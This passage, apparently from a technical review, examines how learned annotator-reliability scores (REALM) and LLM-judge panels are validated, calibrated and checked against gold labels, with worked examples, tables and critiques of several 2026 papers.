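A learned score can work well for one of these uses and poorly for another, as it did when Ghiasvand and colleagues tested PIQA's two-choice questions with annotators of accuracy 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The reliable annotator's weight of 0.28 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.64, which is a poor estimate of 0.9. But the weights ranked the annotators correctly and worked well in training, where the base model came within two points of its accuracy with true labels.

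Converting weights to accuracies preserves the order of the annotators within one task but can change it across tasks. For example, a weight of 0.50 on a two-class task corresponds to an accuracy of 0.75, while a weight of 0.55 on a five-class task corresponds to only 0.64.

Predicting an annotator's skill on a new task is the most demanding use of the score. REALM learns nothing about an annotator's skill on a task they haven't labeled, so a project would have to guess it from their other tasks. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on two others. Averaging the two weak tasks would predict 10% accuracy on the strong one. Leaving out each task in turn and predicting its accuracy from the others would reveal this error.

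### The weights that REALM recovered

Ghiasvand and colleagues compare the learned weights directly with the accuracies they set for the three simulated annotators, which are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each question has one label. Weights and accuracies are on different scales, so the table below converts the accuracies into weights. An accuracy of 0.1 is below chance on every dataset, so the closest weight REALM can give is 0.

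| Dataset | Classes | Passes through the training data | Matching weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 0.8 | 0.80, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 2.9 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 | 0.82, 0.33, 0.02 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 3.6 | 0.875, 0.375, 0 | 0.89, 0.39, 0.02 |
| ARC | 4 | 9.5 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 | 0.95, 0.71, 0.21 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 28 | 0.85, 0.25, 0 | 0.99, 0.82, 0.00 |

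On OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, the learned weights for all three annotators are close to the weights that match their accuracies. The middle annotator's 0.33 on OpenBookQA, for example, is the correct weight for an accuracy of 0.5, not a shrunken estimate of that accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues, however, describe the estimates as accurate for reliable annotators and "shrunk toward zero" for unreliable ones, which they explain by noting that the objective needs only relative reliability.

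After conversion, the lowest scores overstate accuracy, which is the opposite of the error this description suggests. On OpenBookQA, a weight of 0.02 converts to an accuracy of 0.265, while the true accuracy is 0.1. Reading 0.02 as an accuracy would mean expecting 98 wrong labels in every 100. The conversion gives about 74, and the simulation produces 90. Ghiasvand and colleagues are right to warn against treating low scores as accuracies, but the conversion and the floor at zero explain most of the discrepancy on these two datasets.

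### Where the conversion does not help

On ARC and PubMedQA, the middle annotator's weight converts to accuracies of 0.78 and 0.88, which is far too high for someone who is right half the time. These two datasets have the smallest training sets, and the model went through them most often. The likely cause is memorisation, which makes annotators look better than they are, as in MBEM. The five datasets differ in other ways too, so the pattern doesn't prove this.

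In a longer run of 2,000 training steps, the reliable annotator's weight on ARC rose from 0.58 to 1.00, which Ghiasvand and colleagues describe as sharpening towards the true value. But an accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to a weight of 0.87, so the weight overshot, which is again consistent with memorisation.

On PIQA, the reliable annotator's weight is much too low. Weak identifiability may be the reason, but an overconfident model would have the same effect. Suppose the model's top answer is right 66% of the time, about the base model's accuracy, and its errors are independent of the annotator's. The reliable annotator then agrees with it on 62.8% of questions. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.66, the best-fitting weight is 0.80, which is correct. If the model gives it 0.95, the best-fitting weight is 0.28, because the fit attributes too many of the disagreements to the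 annotator's errors.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated pools of five and ten annotators, with accuracies spread evenly from 0.9 to 0.1, and calculated the rank correlation between true and learned values:

| Dataset | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ARC | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| PIQA | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| PubMedQA | 0.92 | 0.82 |

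With ten annotators, a correlation of 0.82 means that an annotator's estimated rank is typically about 1.7 places from their true rank. That is accurate enough to separate the best annotators from the worst, but not to choose between two with adjacent ranks.

The 0.98 on PIQA needs careful interpretation because three of the five annotators have accuracies of 0.5 or lower, so the best-fitting weight for all three is 0. A sigmoid never reaches 0, and the order of these three weights may reflect only how fast each was falling when training stopped. For the real datasets, Ghiasvand and colleagues report that the weights follow each worker's agreement with the gold labels, but they give no figures.

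### Six checks

A project has to plan the first two of these checks before labelling starts. The other four use the fitted model.

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gold items for each annotator and task | Swapped classes, scores on the wrong scale, shared errors | Small differences, and failures on items unlike the gold ones |
| 2. Planned overlap | Agreement that the scores don't explain | Swapped classes, and which of two groups is right |
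| 3. Refits from different starting points | Several competing solutions | A wrong solution that every start reaches |
| 4. Bootstrap intervals for each cell | Scores based on too few labels | Any bias that the resampled data repeat |
| 5. Simulation from the fitted model | Annotators worse than chance, inflated scores | Wrong assumptions that still fit the data |
| 6. Prediction of held-out labels | Memorised labels, unnecessary parameters | Predictable mistakes |

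**Gold items.** All annotators can label the same gold items, so the earlier example of 50 annotators and six tasks needs only 120 true labels for 20 gold items per task. The annotators still have to supply 6,000 labels. The gold items should be a random sample of the project's items, and annotators shouldn't be able to recognise them.

We can compute an interval for each cell with a method from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). The method treats every accuracy as equally likely before seeing any answers, so after c correct answers out of n, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c) distribution. For 16 correct out of 20, the central 95% of this distribution is practically the same as Wilson's interval, 0.58 to 0.92.

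Even such a wide interval can reveal a large error. The middle annotator on ARC should get about 10 of 20 gold items right. The resulting interval, 0.30 to 0.70, excludes the 0.78 implied by the learned weight. With 300 cells, though, about 15 intervals will miss the true value by chance, so one cell whose interval excludes the model's estimate is weak evidence against the model.

Suppose each of the 50 annotators gives 100 labels on a task, and every item goes to four people. The 1,225 pairs of annotators then share only about six items each, too few to compare individual pairs. Comparing each annotator with everyone else combined gives 300 comparisons. Giving a few annotators, such as those whose scores matter most, more items in common allows more detailed checks.

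**Refits.** Refitting the model with only a new random seed is a weak test, because every run may begin from the same pretrained model or the same majority vote. A better test also changes the initial weights and the number of training steps, and starts one run with the reliable and unreliable annotators swapped. If the runs disagree, averaging them is a mistake, because the average of a solution and its mirror image doesn't describe any annotator. The solution with the highest likelihood can also be wrong, as it was on PIQA, where the answers were inverted.

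The bootstrap gives each cell an interval by refitting the model on perhaps 200 resampled datasets. Each dataset has as many items as the original, drawn at random with replacement, and each drawn item keeps all its labels. The middle 95% of a cell's values across the refits is its interval. If some refits have swapped the classes, the class names need to be matched before the intervals are computed.

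Refitting a language model 200 times for a bootstrap takes a lot of compute. Refitting only the annotators' weights takes less, but it leaves out the uncertainty from the model. The bootstrap also fails for an annotator who labeled every gold item correctly, because every resample gives an accuracy of 1 and the interval has no width.

**Simulation.** For REALM, draw a true label for each item from the model's prediction. Each annotator then copies it with a probability equal to their weight and otherwise guesses. Keeping the real pattern of who labelled what, compare the simulated rates of agreement with the observed ones. Two annotators with weights w₁ and w₂ should agree at a rate of

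1/K + w₁w₂(1 − 1/K)

The simulated annotators in the table of learned weights shared no questions. If they had, this check would have compared the following rates, assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly:

| Dataset | Accuracies 0.9 and 0.5: predicted | Actual | Accuracies 0.9 and 0.1: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| OpenBookQA | 45% | 47% | 26% | 12% |
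| RiddleSense | 48% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| ARC | 76% | 47% | 40% | 12% |
| PubMedQA | 87% | 48% | 33% | 14% |

With 100 shared questions, the standard error is at most five points, so the check would detect the inflated scores on ARC and PubMedQA without gold items. It would also show that the least accurate annotator isn't guessing on any dataset, although on RiddleSense the gap is only about three standard errors. It would not detect that the reliable annotator's weight on PIQA is too low, because the other two weights are almost 0 and the product hardly changes.

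A good match doesn't prove that the model is right. In the example of three annotators, two of whom shared a bad habit, the wrong accuracies reproduced every agreement rate exactly. Simulated data can also show whether a project of this size could recover the annotators' reliabilities even if all the assumptions held. We know the true reliabilities behind the simulated data, so we can refit the model and compare its estimates with the true values.

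One way to check a learned expertise score is to hold out some whole items from training, then use each annotator's score to predict the labels they gave those items. Hiding only one annotator's label isn't enough, because the model might memorise the item from another annotator's label.

If the model identifies every right answer, the average log-likelihood per label for the middle annotator on ARC is −1.24 with the correct weight of 0.33. With the learned weight of 0.71, it is −1.43, which is worse than the −1.39 from treating every option as equally likely. The same comparison can show whether separate scores for each task predict labels better than one score per annotator.

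An annotator who always makes the same mistake is easy to predict, so this check doesn't measure correctness. The same limit applies to the method for panels of language-model judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026). It predicts each judge's response to an item from the other judges' responses, using a hidden preference that represents the panel's consensus. It marks an item as risky when the predicted preference is close to even, when judges' responses differ from the predicted ones, or when a change such as swapping the answer order shifts the verdict.

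Across five benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong on 14.7% of the half of items that this method rated safest. The best simple alternative rated items by how close the panel's average probability was to 50%, and the majority vote was wrong on 17.4% of its safest half. Changing the order of the answers can reveal problems that don't show up in the votes. On one item from Chatbot Arena, the judges unanimously chose the wrong answer, but Ba and colleagues flagged the item because, in their model, the verdict was unusually sensitive to order. An item would still look safe if the judges shared a mistake that didn't depend on the order.

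### Bounds on a judge's error rates

Labels from a few trusted people can also improve the estimates instead of only testing them. Shen and colleagues estimate how often a language model's answers fail, using a small set of answers labelled by both people and a judge model, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. Let θ be the failure rate, s the probability that the judge flags a failure, and f the probability that it flags an acceptable answer. In the larger set, the judge flags answers at a rate of

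f + (s − f)θ

Ordinary maximum likelihood estimation fits θ, s and f together using both sets. When there are few human labels, s and f can drift to implausible values. Shen and colleagues prevent this by keeping each within a 75% interval, calculated from the human-labelled answers using the same Beta distribution as above.

Suppose people label 100 answers and find 20 failures. The judge flagged 16 of those failures and 8 of the 80 acceptable answers. The bounds are then 0.67 to 0.87 for s, the share of failures the judge flags, and 0.07 to 0.15 for f, the share of acceptable answers it flags. If the judge flags 24% of the other answers, their failure rate must be between about 13% and 28%, with a value near 20% most likely given the human labels.

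The bounds come from human labels that the likelihood already uses, so they add no information. They limit how far the judge's labels can change the estimates of its own reliability. They are fairly tight, since a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less variance. Their intervals narrow as human labels accumulate, but fixed bounds that exclude the true value would leave a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, the bound on f matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, a small error in f causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in s.

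The gains over the best alternatives without bounds were modest. On toxic comments and the safety of chatbot answers, mean squared error was up to about 9% lower, roughly the improvement that 10% more human labels would give. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the chatbot answers. Both versions helped most when human labels were scarce. So far the method covers only yes-or-no judgements.

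### Choosing which items people label

Projects usually pick the items for human labelling at random, and a small random sample can be unrepresentative. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to choose a better one. Their goal is to estimate how closely a judge's ratings correlate with people's ratings across a whole dataset. The method works as follows:

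1. Have the judge and several other models rate every item.
2. Calculate the judge's average correlation with the other models on the full dataset.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
4. Choose the subset on which the judge's average correlation with the other models is closest to its value on the full dataset.
5. Have people rate that subset, and calculate the judge's correlation with them.

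Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts, using 5 to 50 human-labelled items. The estimation error, averaged over four measures of agreement, was 18.7% lower than with random selection. Matching random selection's accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels. On the medical dataset, one measure needed 25 labels instead of 50, which would save about $1,042 if experts cost $500 an hour and take five minutes per item.

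This benefit isn't reliable within a single project. When Unell and colleagues averaged errors over 40 trials, their method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons. In individual trials it did better only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels only about half the time. The method seems to help mainly by avoiding the occasional very bad sample.

The method also assumes that a subset that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models will misrepresent its agreement with people. This assumption may fail when the models share errors that people don't make, and on some datasets the method did worse than random selection. Unell and colleagues warn that reliability in their sense is different from accuracy, since a judge can correlate perfectly with people's ratings and still be too harsh on every item.

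### Calibrating a panel instead of pruning it

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that a project should usually keep its weak judges once it has measured them. In theory, if we know how every judge behaves, adding one can't make the best possible prediction worse. This is true even of judges who are usually wrong on yes-or-no questions, since we can reverse their answers.

Li tested this on four benchmarks in which one of two responses is known to be better. Half the pairs served to measure each judge's accuracy and to calibrate the panel's combined probability, by fitting a curve that maps it to how often the answer was right. The other half served for testing. The table gives the log-loss, the average of −log of the probability assigned to the true answer, so lower is better:

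| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Best five judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

These losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, the full panel was right on 74% of pairs before calibration and on almost 100% afterwards. Calibration's only input for each pair is the panel's combined probability, and adjusting that number shouldn't be able to correct nearly every mistake.

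A more likely explanation is that the data almost always code the better response as 1, so a calibration method could learn to output 1 every time, whatever the judges say. Two other results fit this explanation. The calibrated probabilities Li plots for three datasets are all above 0.8. The most flexible calibration methods also reach a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, which is the loss from giving the correct answer the maximum allowed probability, 0.999, on every pair. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration half of the data, but memorising those pairs wouldn't help a method predict the others.

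This is an inference from the published figures, and Li doesn't discuss the possibility. Randomly exchanging the codes of the two responses and repeating the analysis would show whether it is right. If it is, the table provides little evidence about whether weak judges help. The results before calibration favour pruning, because the best five judges were right on 79.3% of JudgeBench pairs and 95.9% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 73.9% and 93.6% for all judges. The full panel was also badly overconfident on JudgeBench. Its log-loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. Correlated errors would cause this, because the method counts each judge as independent evidence.

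How many judges to keep also depends on the number of human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, a 2026 paper, makes this argument for methods that learn from the whole pattern of votes. Ten judges answering a yes-or-no question can produce 1,024 patterns, so 200 labelled items would leave at least 824 unseen.
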